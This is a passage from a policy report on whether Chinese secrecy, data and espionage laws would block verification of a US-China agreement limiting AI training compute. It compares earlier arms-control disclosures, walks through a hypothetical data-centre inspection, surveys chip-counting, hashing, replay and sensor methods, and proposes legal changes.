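Beijing said it made the offer to support non-proliferation. The offer also answered a complaint from states without nuclear weapons that they had to open their civil nuclear industries to inspectors while the nuclear powers did not. China had a more practical motive at the Shaanxi plant, because Russia had supplied the centrifuges under a deal that provided for safeguards.

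A state can stop voluntary disclosures without breaching any treaty. In the late 1990s, China and eight other states agreed to publish yearly figures for their civil plutonium. China's last declaration seems to have covered 2016, and it has not given a clear public reason for stopping. It stopped while it was building reactors and reprocessing plants that could produce plutonium for weapons.

An AI agreement on the voluntary offer model would be easy for China to sign but could not limit what China did. The IAEA does not need to account for all of China's nuclear material, because China is already known to have nuclear weapons. But a limit on training runs would mean little if each state could choose which data centres inspectors see.

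### The test-ban stations and the data that stopped

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it cannot come into force until both do. A preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of 337 stations and laboratories. The network detects tremors and sound waves in the air and sea, and samples the air for radioactive particles. China hosts 11 of the stations and one laboratory.

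For many years China built monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but did not send regular data from them. The usual explanation was that, because the treaty was not in force, Chinese officials saw no settled basis in domestic law for sending a continuous stream of data to a foreign organisation. China does not seem to have published a full account of its reasons. After talks in Beijing in August 2013, it agreed to begin sending data for testing. The treaty's organisation certified the first Chinese station, at Lanzhou, in December 2016, and four more by January 2018.

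The data then stopped again. In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of frequently blocking them and suggested that it might be hiding small nuclear tests. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. The organisation in Vienna gave a routine explanation, saying that data from all five certified stations had stopped in 2018, once testing and certification were complete, and had resumed in August 2019, after the operators signed contracts to run the stations.

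Both explanations may be partly true. Negotiations over who pays for a station are an ordinary reason for delay, but they need not have taken more than a year if Beijing had wanted the data to keep flowing. Outsiders could not tell whether China was disputing the money or hiding something, and the American report drew the more hostile conclusion. A gap in the data from a Chinese data centre would probably cause the same argument.

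China had little to fear from the content of the data. A seismic station in Lanzhou mostly records earthquakes, and stations in Kazakhstan, Mongolia and elsewhere would pick up a large test at the Chinese test site anyway. All signatories can receive the data, so China also gets recordings from the rest of the world, including those of North Korean tests close to its border. Compute logs, by contrast, describe the host's own activities in detail, and stations in neighbouring countries could not collect the same information.

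### The four cases compared

| | Audit papers | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards | Test-ban stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What China disclosed | Work papers and testimony | Declarations, plant records, some samples | Material accounts and designs of a few civil sites | Seismic and air-monitoring data |
| Recipient | PCAOB, which can pass information to the SEC | OPCW; declarations also go to other parties | IAEA | Organisation in Vienna, then all signatories |
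| Where foreigners viewed it | Hong Kong in 2022; also Shanghai by 2026 | At the plants and in The Hague | At the sites and in Vienna | Vienna and signatories' own data centres |
| Who vetted or controlled it | The audited company, then the CSRC | National authority in the industry ministry | China Atomic Energy Authority | Chinese station operators and their supervisors |
| What moved Beijing | Threat of delisting | Equal duties, chemical trade, Japan's clean-up | Diplomatic standing, Russian supply terms | Global data, contracts, diplomatic standing |

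In all four cases a Chinese body acts as an intermediary between the foreign organisation and the company or site. This satisfies Chinese law, but it also lets Beijing cut off the flow of information, as it did with the plutonium declarations and the test-ban data. Only the PCAOB has a penalty ready if that happens. The other three organisations can complain or report the problem to their members, who would then have to agree on a response.

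The cases differ most in who decides what inspectors see. China draws up the list of nuclear sites open to inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules determine which chemical plants a state must declare, and the OPCW chooses which of those to inspect. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, can choose any audit within its powers, including audits of state-owned companies. To find a hidden training run, an AI inspectorate would need nearly as much freedom to choose as the PCAOB has, and China granted that freedom only when more than a trillion dollars of its companies' market value was at stake.

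American regulators read the audit papers themselves, and the US government can receive the chemical declarations and the test-ban data, so Chinese secrecy law does not rule out regular disclosure to the United States. But none of the arrangements in this section has given foreigners regular access to an active Chinese military programme. The work on Japan's abandoned weapons comes closest to an exception, but the military secrets involved were Japanese and eighty years old.

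## Inspecting a Chinese data centre

Inspecting an AI data centre would raise more problems under Chinese law than sending a model report or an incident alert. Foreigners would bring equipment into the country, look at working machines and question staff, and nobody could approve in advance everything they might learn. At a commercial site, Chinese officials could lawfully approve nearly every step, but the power to do so is split among at least half a dozen agencies. Newer technical methods could greatly reduce what inspectors see, though someone would still have to enter the building to install and check the equipment.

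### What the proposals would let inspectors see

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI computing. Seven call for on-site inspectors, four for monitoring features built into the chips, and three for rerunning some of the work operators declare.

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the verification methods they surveyed need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. This helps to explain why so many plans rely on inspectors. Counting chips needs no new technology, for example, whereas a chip that proved its own location by answering signals from servers around the world would first need better protection against tampering. This is awkward for China because the methods that are ready now reveal the most to foreigners.

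Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it would show | What it would need in China |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip did | Chips that both sides trust, which may mean replacing existing ones |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Devices on the operator's cables |
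| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings | Sensors in the building, and a secure cluster for rerunning declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Legal protection for staff |
| Interviews | Gaps and contradictions in the operator's account | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Whatever foreign agencies can collect | No consent, though China would treat much of it as espionage |

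The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods and makes on-site checks continuous. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it started. The American inspector could therefore block a Chinese company's run even if it was within the treaty's limits. If the treaty body decided it could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

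The draft also contains confidentiality duties. Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from a training facility, and after a challenge inspection they may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the United States and China would each run its own verification effort, which would build on its intelligence agencies and draw on everything the treaty body received. Chinese state security officers would therefore have good reason to see an inspector's notes as material for American intelligence, and their only reliable way to keep a secret from the United States would be to prevent inspectors from recording it.

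### One inspection, step by step

Suppose American officials suspect a forbidden training run at a commercial data centre near Hangzhou with 10,000 AI chips. China could have blocked an inspection under the draft, so its leaders must have agreed to this one, and Chinese agencies now have 24 hours to get a foreign team into the building. The example assumes that the inspectors have immunity and that the inspectorate is not a foreign law enforcement body.

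| Step | Main Chinese provisions | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the inspectors | Counter-Espionage Law and border rules, on refusing entry | Probably the foreign ministry and the Ministry of State Security |
| Visas | Exit and Entry Administration Law | Foreign ministry and its embassies |
| Entering the site | State Secrets Law, Article 40, if the site is military or secret | Operator; the authorities responsible for any secret area |
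| Bringing in equipment | Customs rules; Counter-Espionage Law, Article 15; Surveying and Mapping Law | Customs; Ministry of State Security; surveying authorities for devices that measure location |
| Viewing chips and logs | State Secrets Law; Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4; 2026 supply chain rules, Article 13 | Operator; secrecy administration in doubtful cases |
| Interviews | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4; trade secret rules | Employer; the government for anything bearing on national security |
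| Taking samples | Data export rules; technology export controls | Cyberspace Administration for important data; Ministry of Commerce for restricted technology |
| Leaving with notes | State Secrets Law, Article 28; data export rules | The department responsible for any secret; Cyberspace Administration for important data |

Officials would have to vet the inspectors and issue their visas months before any inspection. Scher and colleagues propose lists of inspectors whom both sides have approved. China could use the vetting to exclude anyone who had worked for an American intelligence agency, and the United States could exclude Chinese candidates on the same grounds. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets officials refuse a visa without giving a reason, so the agreement would need to guarantee visas to everyone on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention guarantees its inspectors multiple-entry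 visas valid for at least two years.

While the team travels, the draft allows a party's officials to inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Chinese police would have to do this, perhaps with an American observer at the gate, because foreign officials have no power to search anyone in China.

Inspectors' equipment could cause more legal trouble than the inspectors themselves. Article 15 of the Counter-Espionage Law bans anyone from unlawfully holding or using special espionage equipment, and the state security authorities decide what counts. A device that copies the traffic on a data centre's cables is hard to distinguish from a wiretap. Immunity might protect the inspector who brought it, but not a Chinese technician who helped to connect it. The Surveying and Mapping Law also requires foreigners to get approval for surveying in China, which could cover a camera that records satellite-positioning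 coordinates with each picture. The two governments could avoid disputes when inspectors arrive by agreeing on a list of equipment and keeping approved devices in China under joint seal.

Once inside, the team would compare the chips with the register and read the operator's logs. Reading serial numbers could fall under Article 13 of the State Council's supply chain rules. Morgan Lewis' *China enacts first comprehensive regulations on industrial and supply chain security* (2026) notes that the rules do not define the "investigations or information collection" that the article restricts. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes Article 13 as a ban on unauthorised audits, aimed at those required by foreign rules. An inspection authorised by the Chinese government should therefore be lawful. The authorisation would need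 to explicitly mention serial numbers, because an inspector could use them to trace the chips' suppliers.

The inspectors would then ask engineers about any gaps in the logs. Officials would need to approve the topics beforehand, because the engineers have no immunity.

In a data centre, a sample might be a copy of part of the logs, a snapshot of a model's weights or a chip for laboratory tests. Inspectors could not take weights away themselves. If the treaty body requested a copy, it would go through official channels, and the Chinese government would have to obtain or waive any export approvals. Testing a chip abroad could reveal how well Chinese factories make processors, so China would probably insist on a laboratory inside the country.

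Article 28 of the State Secrets Law covers notebooks as well as drives. The inspectors could write their findings at the site on an agreed form, and Chinese officials could check it before the team left. The agreement could let those officials withhold passages but require the inspectors to record each omission and its subject, because the report would be useless if officials could delete anything they liked. The Cyberspace Administration would have to approve the form's contents in advance, because an ordinary security assessment can take eleven weeks.

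### Commercial, shared and closed sites

The procedure above would work best at a site with only commercial customers. If the state has not designated the site as critical infrastructure and no customer does secret work, the remaining objections are mostly about trade secrets. The operator could replace customers' names with codes in the logs and reveal a name only if the inspectors found a suspicious job. The operator may not know whether any of its customers' work is secret, so it would have to ask them in advance.

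If the armed forces rent capacity at a data centre, the military authorities would have to approve at least part of the visit, and the share of the machines used by the armed forces may be a state secret. The operator could move military work to a separate hall with its own power supply and cables, and admit inspectors only to the rest of the site. But on the assumptions in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s would need only about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so even a fairly small closed hall could hide a forbidden training run.

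Restricting the cables between halls would help a little. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass in or out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. But by the same arithmetic, 128 H100s working alone could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. The agreement would therefore also have to limit how many such groups the military could keep and how long they could run unchecked.

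If the operator could move military jobs off the shared machines in the 24 hours before the inspection, it could also remove a forbidden training run. The inspectors would need a record of what it had moved, and that record might be secret.

Foreign inspectors would probably not get into a closed military site. Besides Article 40 of the State Secrets Law, the Military Facilities Protection Law bars outsiders from entering restricted military zones, or photographing, measuring or describing them, without military approval. The armed forces could approve an inspection, but they would have little reason to, and the Pentagon would probably be no more willing to admit Chinese inspectors to its sites.

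Inspectors could stay outside the fence. Scher and colleagues mention the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving them. A missile has to leave a factory by road or rail, but a trained model can leave a data centre through a cable or stay there. Outside checks on power use and heat would give only clues. An agreement would then have to exempt these sites, limit the number of chips they could hold, or rely on automatic devices that Chinese military staff installed and maintained. Any of these choices would give the United States less assurance about the sites that worried it most.

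### Methods that disclose less

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a data centre while showing foreigners less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into approaches based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. Researchers from the United States and China contributed to the paper, which says that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will require work with public authorities and industry.

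*Counting chips* is the simplest task. Inspectors do not need to check every machine. If the operator had misreported 5 per cent of its servers, checking 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported server. So China could keep the full list of serial numbers secret and reveal only those in the sample.

*Analysing logs inside China* means running an agreed program on a computer at the site and sending only its result to the inspectorate. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which confidential data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. This is useful because China's data export rules apply to important data even when they are encrypted. The system could in principle use existing components, but it would still require guards, access controls and physical inspection.

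*Cryptographic commitments* let an operator commit to the contents of its records without revealing them. The operator runs a file through a *hash function*, which produces a short string of characters called a hash. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could save snapshots of the weights during training, and a record of the data it used. An inspectorate that held the hashes could later check that the developer had not altered the snapshots or the record.

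*Rerunning a sample* tests whether the training record was true when it was made. A secure facility that both sides trust starts from one saved snapshot, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that it arrives at the following snapshot. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay another company to adapt a model. The company seals its record before a random draw decides which steps to repeat, so it cannot prepare just those steps. The version tested so far draws its random numbers locally. Two rival governments would need the numbers to come from a public source, and they would also need proof that the data came from the agreed dataset, which this version does not provide.

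Sensors that report only yes or no disclose the least. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor learns nothing else.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different sensor, a probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering users' requests, and trained a monitor to raise an alarm when the current looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a model of only 168 million parameters and did not include an operator who adapted their methods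 to the monitor.

| Method | Maturity in late 2026 | What still leaves China |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Ready | Totals, types and some serial numbers |
| Analysing logs on site | Design | The agreed result |
| Commitments to a training record | Prototypes for commercial use | Hashes and the times they were made |
| Rerunning a sample | Prototypes, but no known facility that both governments trust | The result; also weights and data if the facility is abroad |
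| Yes-or-no sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips | Alarms and their times |

### How a sealed traffic record would work

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply commitments to everything that enters or leaves a data centre. At the Hangzhou site, their method would work as follows:

1. The operator routes every cable to the outside world through a gateway device. Inspectors confirm that no other connection exists.
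2. The device overwrites parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, and evens out the timing. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it needs, and each commits to its numbers before seeing the other's.
3. The device computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the inspectorate over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on the fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
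4. The operator stores the original traffic.
5. Later, the inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
6. The operator delivers that traffic to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the declared work to see whether it gives the same output.
7. The facility tells the inspectorate whether the records match.

The inspectorate would need to check relatively few records. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would give the inspectorate a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled.

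The method has a serious gap because it is meant to catch the results of hidden work as they leave the building. A state that trained a forbidden model and used it only inside the building would send out little or nothing suspicious. An operator could also smuggle a model out in the answers sent to users, by encoding it in choices between words that were almost equally likely to come next. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They expect that more exact reruns could largely prevent such leaks.

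Nobody seems to have built the device yet. The designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a large data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Companies already process traffic at close to that speed for other purposes.

### Do these methods remove the legal problem?

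The hope behind verification research is that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). Such tools could well protect weights, code and training data, but they are less likely to satisfy Chinese law, which also controls who enters a site, what equipment they bring and what they can infer.

The main legal benefit of a device that can send only hashes or a yes or no is that officials could clear its output format once, as they could with a standard form for incident alerts. An inspector's notebook might contain anything, so someone has to review it every time.

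Hashes would need that clearance. They are data under the Data Security Law, though very unlikely to be important data, since nobody can read the original from them. But a cautious official might treat a hash of a secret file like a summary of it, which the State Secrets Law would protect. The official would also have reason to worry that, if a spy later stole the file, a foreign government could use the hash to prove it was genuine.

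The sealed traffic record creates a new legal problem, because the operator must keep users' conversations for as long as the agreement requires. The Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to keep personal information for the shortest time necessary, unless a law or State Council regulation provides otherwise. China would probably have to issue a regulation allowing longer retention.

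Even a yes-or-no answer can be a state secret, because the legal test is the harm a leak would do. A sensor showing that a military cluster had suddenly gone from idle to full use might reveal preparations for an operation. An inspectorate could also combine answers. If it could choose a new threshold each time, it would need only ten answers to place a site's computing power in one of 1,024 equal ranges. The agreement would therefore have to fix both the questions and how often the inspectorate could ask them. Reporting once a month whether a site had stayed within its limit would reveal much less than a live signal, but the inspectorate would learn of a violation later.

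Both sides must also trust the equipment. Chinese officials would fear that an American sensor recorded more than it reported, and American officials would fear that a Chinese one had been built to miss violations. Cankaya and colleagues cite research that found no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture. Their gateway needs no jointly trusted processor because each side can watch the other's components. Someone still has to guard the building and check the cables, so visas, site access and equipment approvals remain necessary.

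A sensor can also fail because of how the inspectors set it up. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the meter reports accurately and that the declared work really ran, and notes that a meter alone cannot confirm the second assumption. Kimpson's monitor depends on a recording, made on the operator's own chips, that contains only permitted work. When he added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chips during the recording, which would require more access at the start in exchange for less later.

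The location of the secure facility raises a similar problem. If it were in Singapore, the operator would have to export the weights and data that the method was supposed to protect. If it were in China, the data could stay in the country, but American technicians would need regular access. The facility might also need the same type of chip as the original site, and the United States might have to license advanced chips for it.

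Finally, someone has to investigate when a sensor raises an alarm. If every chip at the Hangzhou site produced false alarms at the rate of the one Kimpson tested, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An inspectorate could ignore most isolated alarms, because real training usually involves many chips at once. But if alarms came from hundreds of chips together, it would have to ask for the logs, an explanation from the engineers and perhaps a visit. Chinese officials would then face requests for the disclosures the sensor was meant to avoid, when the United States already suspected a violation.

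## What Chinese law would have to provide, and whether law is the real obstacle

China could remove most of the legal obstacles to an AI agreement without amending any statute. The statutes largely leave the procedures for approving disclosures to lower-level rules, so the State Council could put most of what is needed into one regulation. The legislature would need to act only to ratify an agreement that gave inspectors immunity and to change the law to protect employees who report violations without permission.

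### The legal changes, one by one

| What China would need | Lowest level that would probably do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Declassification of an item | Decision by the body that classified it | The item loses protection against everyone |
| Standing approval to share items that stay secret | State Council regulation; Central Military Commission for military secrets | Anything the approval does not list |
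| Standing approval to give data to foreign enforcement bodies | Written decision by the competent authorities; State Council regulation to settle who they are | Requests beyond the agreed terms |
| A named national authority | State Council decision | Whether stronger agencies would obey it |
| Exemption from the security assessment | State Council regulation | Whether the data are also a state secret |
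| Immunity for inspectors | The agreement itself, once the legislature ratifies it | Local assistants, unless the agreement covers them |
| Protection for staff who give approved answers | State Council regulation | Answers that stray from the approved subjects |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Law | Informal retaliation |

The exemption from the security assessment has to come from the State Council because its own 2024 regulation requires an assessment for important data. The Cybersecurity Law imposes the same duty on operators of critical infrastructure, but it allows other laws and State Council regulations to provide otherwise. The Cyberspace Administration could achieve much the same result alone by announcing that compute totals in an agreed format are not important data. That would be quicker, but the agency could also withdraw the announcement quickly.

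Staff who answer inspectors' questions need a rule that makes their answers lawful, because the espionage offences punish only "unlawful" disclosure. If a State Council regulation obliged an engineer to answer, a prosecutor would struggle to call the answer unlawful. The Supreme People's Court, which defined "intelligence" in 2001, could settle the point with a new interpretation.

A regulation could not protect a whistleblower from prosecution, because whistleblowers speak without approval and only a law can change what counts as a crime. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards protects an informant whose own government retaliates. Their draft therefore provides for whistleblower protection and asylum. Another country can grant asylum without a change in Chinese law, but the whistleblower would first have to get out of China.

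### Two precedents for writing the rules

China has written domestic rules for foreign inspections before, sometimes much faster than at other times. The chemical industry ministry's rules on controlled chemicals date from 10 March 1997, about six weeks before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The nuclear law took about three decades to pass. NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* shows that the bill was already on the five-year plan of the legislature's 1993–1998 Standing Committee. The Standing Committee passed it in September 2025, after three readings over 17 months. By then the International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting Chinese sites for more than 30 years, so China evidently did not need the statute to let inspectors in.

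The nuclear law would also be a poor model for an AI agreement. Xinhua's *China adopts atomic energy law* (2025) highlights the law's statement that China fulfils its treaty obligations, but this does not specify which files an engineer must hand over. Article 50 is more specific. It puts the nuclear industry regulator in charge of safeguards on imported items, and requires it to settle important questions with the foreign and commerce ministries and, if necessary, get the State Council's approval. Other articles keep the usual secrecy duties in place and leave military work to separate rules.

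The current chemical rules are much closer to what an AI agreement would need. Decree 48 of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2018) replaced the 1997 rules in January 2019. Article 42 requires plants above the Convention's thresholds to give inspectors the data they need, answer their questions promptly, show them the areas within their mandate and help with sampling. Companies file their figures through a ministry system, and the officials who handle them must protect commercial and technical secrets. Local governments must help with transport and security.

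These duties extend to local offices and companies. When Xinjiang's industry department passed the decree on to its local offices in a notice, it told them to have companies prepare plans for receiving international inspections. It noted that the region's many small and medium-sized chemical firms were scattered and had uneven technical standards.

The decree has two weaknesses that an AI version would have to avoid. It defines international inspections as "including" initial and routine ones, but does not mention challenge inspections. It also caps the fine for a plant that refuses inspectors at RMB 30,000 (about $4,200), which would be too small to deter a large AI company. Ministries can set only small fines on their own authority, which is another reason to prefer a State Council regulation.

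### A sample provision

An article in such a regulation might say, in plain words:

1. Anyone who develops a model or runs a data centre that the agreement covers must give the national authority the information listed in Annex 1. They must also promptly answer inspectors' questions on the subjects listed in Annex 2, in routine and challenge inspections alike.
2. The secrecy administration and the Cyberspace Administration review both annexes before they take effect. The national authority may then send Annex 1 information to the treaty body without further approval or a security assessment.
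3. Anyone who thinks a particular item or answer contains a state secret must tell the national authority within one day. The authority has three more days to release it, mask part of it or withhold it, and must tell the treaty body that it has withheld something.
4. Information that a person gives under this article counts as lawfully provided.
5. The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for military sites.

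Suppose inspectors at the Hangzhou data centre ask an engineer why the logs show no work for 30 hours in May. If Annex 2 lists gaps in usage records, the engineer can say that the cooling system failed, and paragraph 4 removes the fear of an espionage charge. The same article would let China meet the draft agreement's five-day deadline for clarifying concerns, because its periods of one day and three days leave the government one day to write its reply.

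If the machines were working for the armed forces and the operator had removed the records, the engineer would have to use paragraph 3, and the authority would probably withhold the answer. The inspectors would learn only that it had withheld something, just as they would if the gap concealed a forbidden training run. The provision makes a refusal quick and visible, but the two sides would still need another way to check those 30 hours.

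The review in paragraph 2 would count as the review that the secrecy rules require before anyone gives a secret to foreigners, though the treaty body would still have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Exporting a restricted model's weights would still require a licence from the Ministry of Commerce, and whistleblowers would be no safer.

### Is the law the real obstacle?

Verification researchers have mostly not addressed this question. *How to Catch a GPU* treats verification as a technical problem and lists this as a limitation, adding that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions "may bind earlier than technical limits".

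On one view, the laws are tools that the leadership uses as it likes. Article 3 of the State Secrets Law places secrecy work under the Communist Party's leadership. WilmerHale reads Articles 3 and 4 as letting a Party leading group decide what is a state secret, who may disclose it and when. In practice, the group answers to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. Cory similarly thinks the data laws preserve "maximum discretion for the state", and he calls the cybersecurity review a "discretionary tool of state power". Neither was writing about an AI agreement, but their readings fairly clearly imply that officials will open a file if the leaders want it opened. A carefully drafted regulation would add little, because the leaders could later decide to close the file again.

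The opposing view is that the laws bind the people who have to apply them, whatever the leaders could do in theory. WilmerHale's analysis also supports this view, as the firm warns that uncertainty over who may classify information, and over what counts as a work secret, will increase self-censorship. An official who releases too much risks prison, while one who refuses a foreigner's request usually risks nothing, even though the law provides for disciplining those who classify too much. Cory cites a 2025 study that found that city branches of the Cyberspace Administration differ in their priorities even within one province, with some stressing surveillance and others the local digital economy. The answer a company gets could therefore depend on which office it asks.

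The audit dispute is the best evidence for the view that law is not the real obstacle. As trading bans approached, American inspectors got the papers that Chinese officials had long withheld as secret, before China had changed its secrecy law or finished revising its confidentiality rules. The plutonium declarations also support this view, since China stopped publishing them without any known change in the law.

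Hong Kong's audit regulator waited far longer for the same kinds of papers, although Beijing had little obvious political reason to obstruct a regulator in its own territory. More likely, no senior official was pushing for the transfer, so each bureau that had to approve it took its time. This is what we would expect if the second view is right.

It is harder to tell whether law was the real obstacle in the case of the test-ban stations. The usual explanation for the missing data was a legal doubt, but China agreed to start sending the data when the treaty was not yet in force. Either the doubt was never decisive or somebody senior resolved it.

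On this record, political will decides whether China opens up at all, and the law mainly affects how quickly and reliably information then moves. A leadership decision can get one team into one building, but an AI agreement would need thousands of small disclosures a year, many within days, and the Politburo can't rule on each of them. Without a standing rule, every engineer and duty officer would have to guess whether the leaders' general support covered a particular question, and most would sensibly refuse or wait.

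The first view is hard to test, however, because its supporters can explain any refusal as a lack of will. A fairer test would be a case in which the leaders had publicly backed a specific disclosure and the ministries still failed to deliver it on time. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could become such a case. Neither side seems to have published a procedure for it yet, so Chinese secrecy law can hardly explain the whole delay.

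### What a treaty partner could demand before signing

A partner could first ask China to publish its approval rules. When the 2024 State Secrets Law took effect, Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* predicted implementing regulations on sending secrets abroad, perhaps modelled on the data export rules. The regulations that followed did not name the approving authority, so the partner should ask for the authority's name, its deadlines and the text of the annexes. China would almost certainly refuse to publish its scope-of-secrets lists, but it could confirm in writing that no list covers the items in Annex 1.

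A trial exchange would show whether the rules worked. Belfield places trial data centre audits late in his plan for an international AI agency. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. A trial between two governments could start much sooner and on a smaller scale.

Treasury Secretary Bessent has said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange of testing practices he expects would be a natural first step, but it would do little to test Chinese secrecy law, and neither would a report on an openly released model. The two governments would learn much more from exchanging reports on one closed model each, then letting a small team visit one commercial data centre in each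 country. They could record how many days each agency took and which fields were left blank. Even a smooth trial would be weak evidence about military sites, or about how either side would behave when accused of cheating.

The partner might also want a deadline after which silence counts as consent. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a licence renewal already counts as granted if the authority fails to decide on a timely application before the licence expires. A similar rule would suit compute totals and other general data. It would be dangerous for possible state secrets, because an employee who relied on an office's silence might later learn that the office considered the file secret.

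For those items, an unanswered request could pass automatically to a named vice-premier. The agreement could also let the treaty body record that China had not replied and treat the concern as unresolved. That would give officials a reason to answer, and China would not need to change any law.

### What China could reasonably ask in return

China could ask to decide how strictly the treaty body protects the information China submits, a right it already has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *Section M Confidentiality Supplement to the Declarations* (2008) recognises that states have the final say on the confidentiality grade of their information and on how they deliver it. Under its guidance, states should consider how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give another state or company. The right covers only how information is handled, so a state can't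 use it to leave out something it must declare. An AI agreement could include the same right without weakening verification much.

A limit on how the United States may use the information would be harder to negotiate. China could reasonably refuse to hand over chip serial numbers if American officials could use them to prosecute suppliers or tighten export controls. But such a limit would require the United States to ignore evidence of smuggling in its own files. One compromise would apply the limit only to chips installed before the agreement was signed. This would make the first register much easier for China to file, and the United States could still punish later smuggling.

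China could also ask for inspections at fewer sites. Belfield recommends that inspections cover only the largest clusters and avoid undermining trade secrets. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which could include universities and small companies that have never dealt with foreign inspectors. A higher threshold would exclude them, but a developer could then hide more computing power in sites too small to declare.

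Beijing would probably object most strongly to the asylum clause, which it could portray as an invitation to defect. It might propose that employees report violations only to the national authority. A partner should be reluctant to accept this, because the government may have ordered the violation.

If the treaty body leaked Chinese information, China could fairly expect to pause some disclosures. The agreement would have to prevent this from becoming an easy excuse to withhold information, for example by requiring an independent panel to confirm the leak and limiting the pause to the kind of information that leaked. The OPCW's confidentiality commission offers a starting point, though it settles disputes rather than authorising suspensions.

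Finally, China could insist that the same annexes and deadlines bind American developers, and that Washington publish its approval rules at the same time. Chinese officials would find it much easier to defend opening a data centre in Hangzhou to inspection if Chinese inspectors were visiting one in Texas.

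## Secrecy rules in the United States and the European Union

American and European governments would face many of the same obstacles as China if they signed an agreement that let Chinese inspectors in. US law restricts what a Chinese inspector could see at a data centre in Texas, and some of the newest US controls on AI are unpublished, like many of China's secrecy lists. The main differences are that American and European secrecy laws cover less of what private companies know, and that companies there can challenge officials in independent courts.

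### Classified information in the United States

A 2009 executive order governs most classified information in the United States. It sets three levels of classification, based on how much damage a leak would do, and lists eight categories of information that may be classified. One category, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", is about as broad as the Chinese wording. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new, so the US government could withhold a national chip register for much the same reason as China.

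However, American officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A private developer's weights would not normally qualify. Under the order, officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, whereas a Chinese employee in doubt must protect the information until someone more senior decides. American practice is less open than these rules suggest. A commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded in 1997 that agencies classified far too much.

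Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone, including a private company, creates it. If a safety test led a model to produce such information, the developer could not lawfully show the results to a Chinese inspector.

Some leading American developers also do classified work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon has used special versions of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. Officials would have to shield any such work before a Chinese inspector arrived.

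### Showing technology to a Chinese inspector

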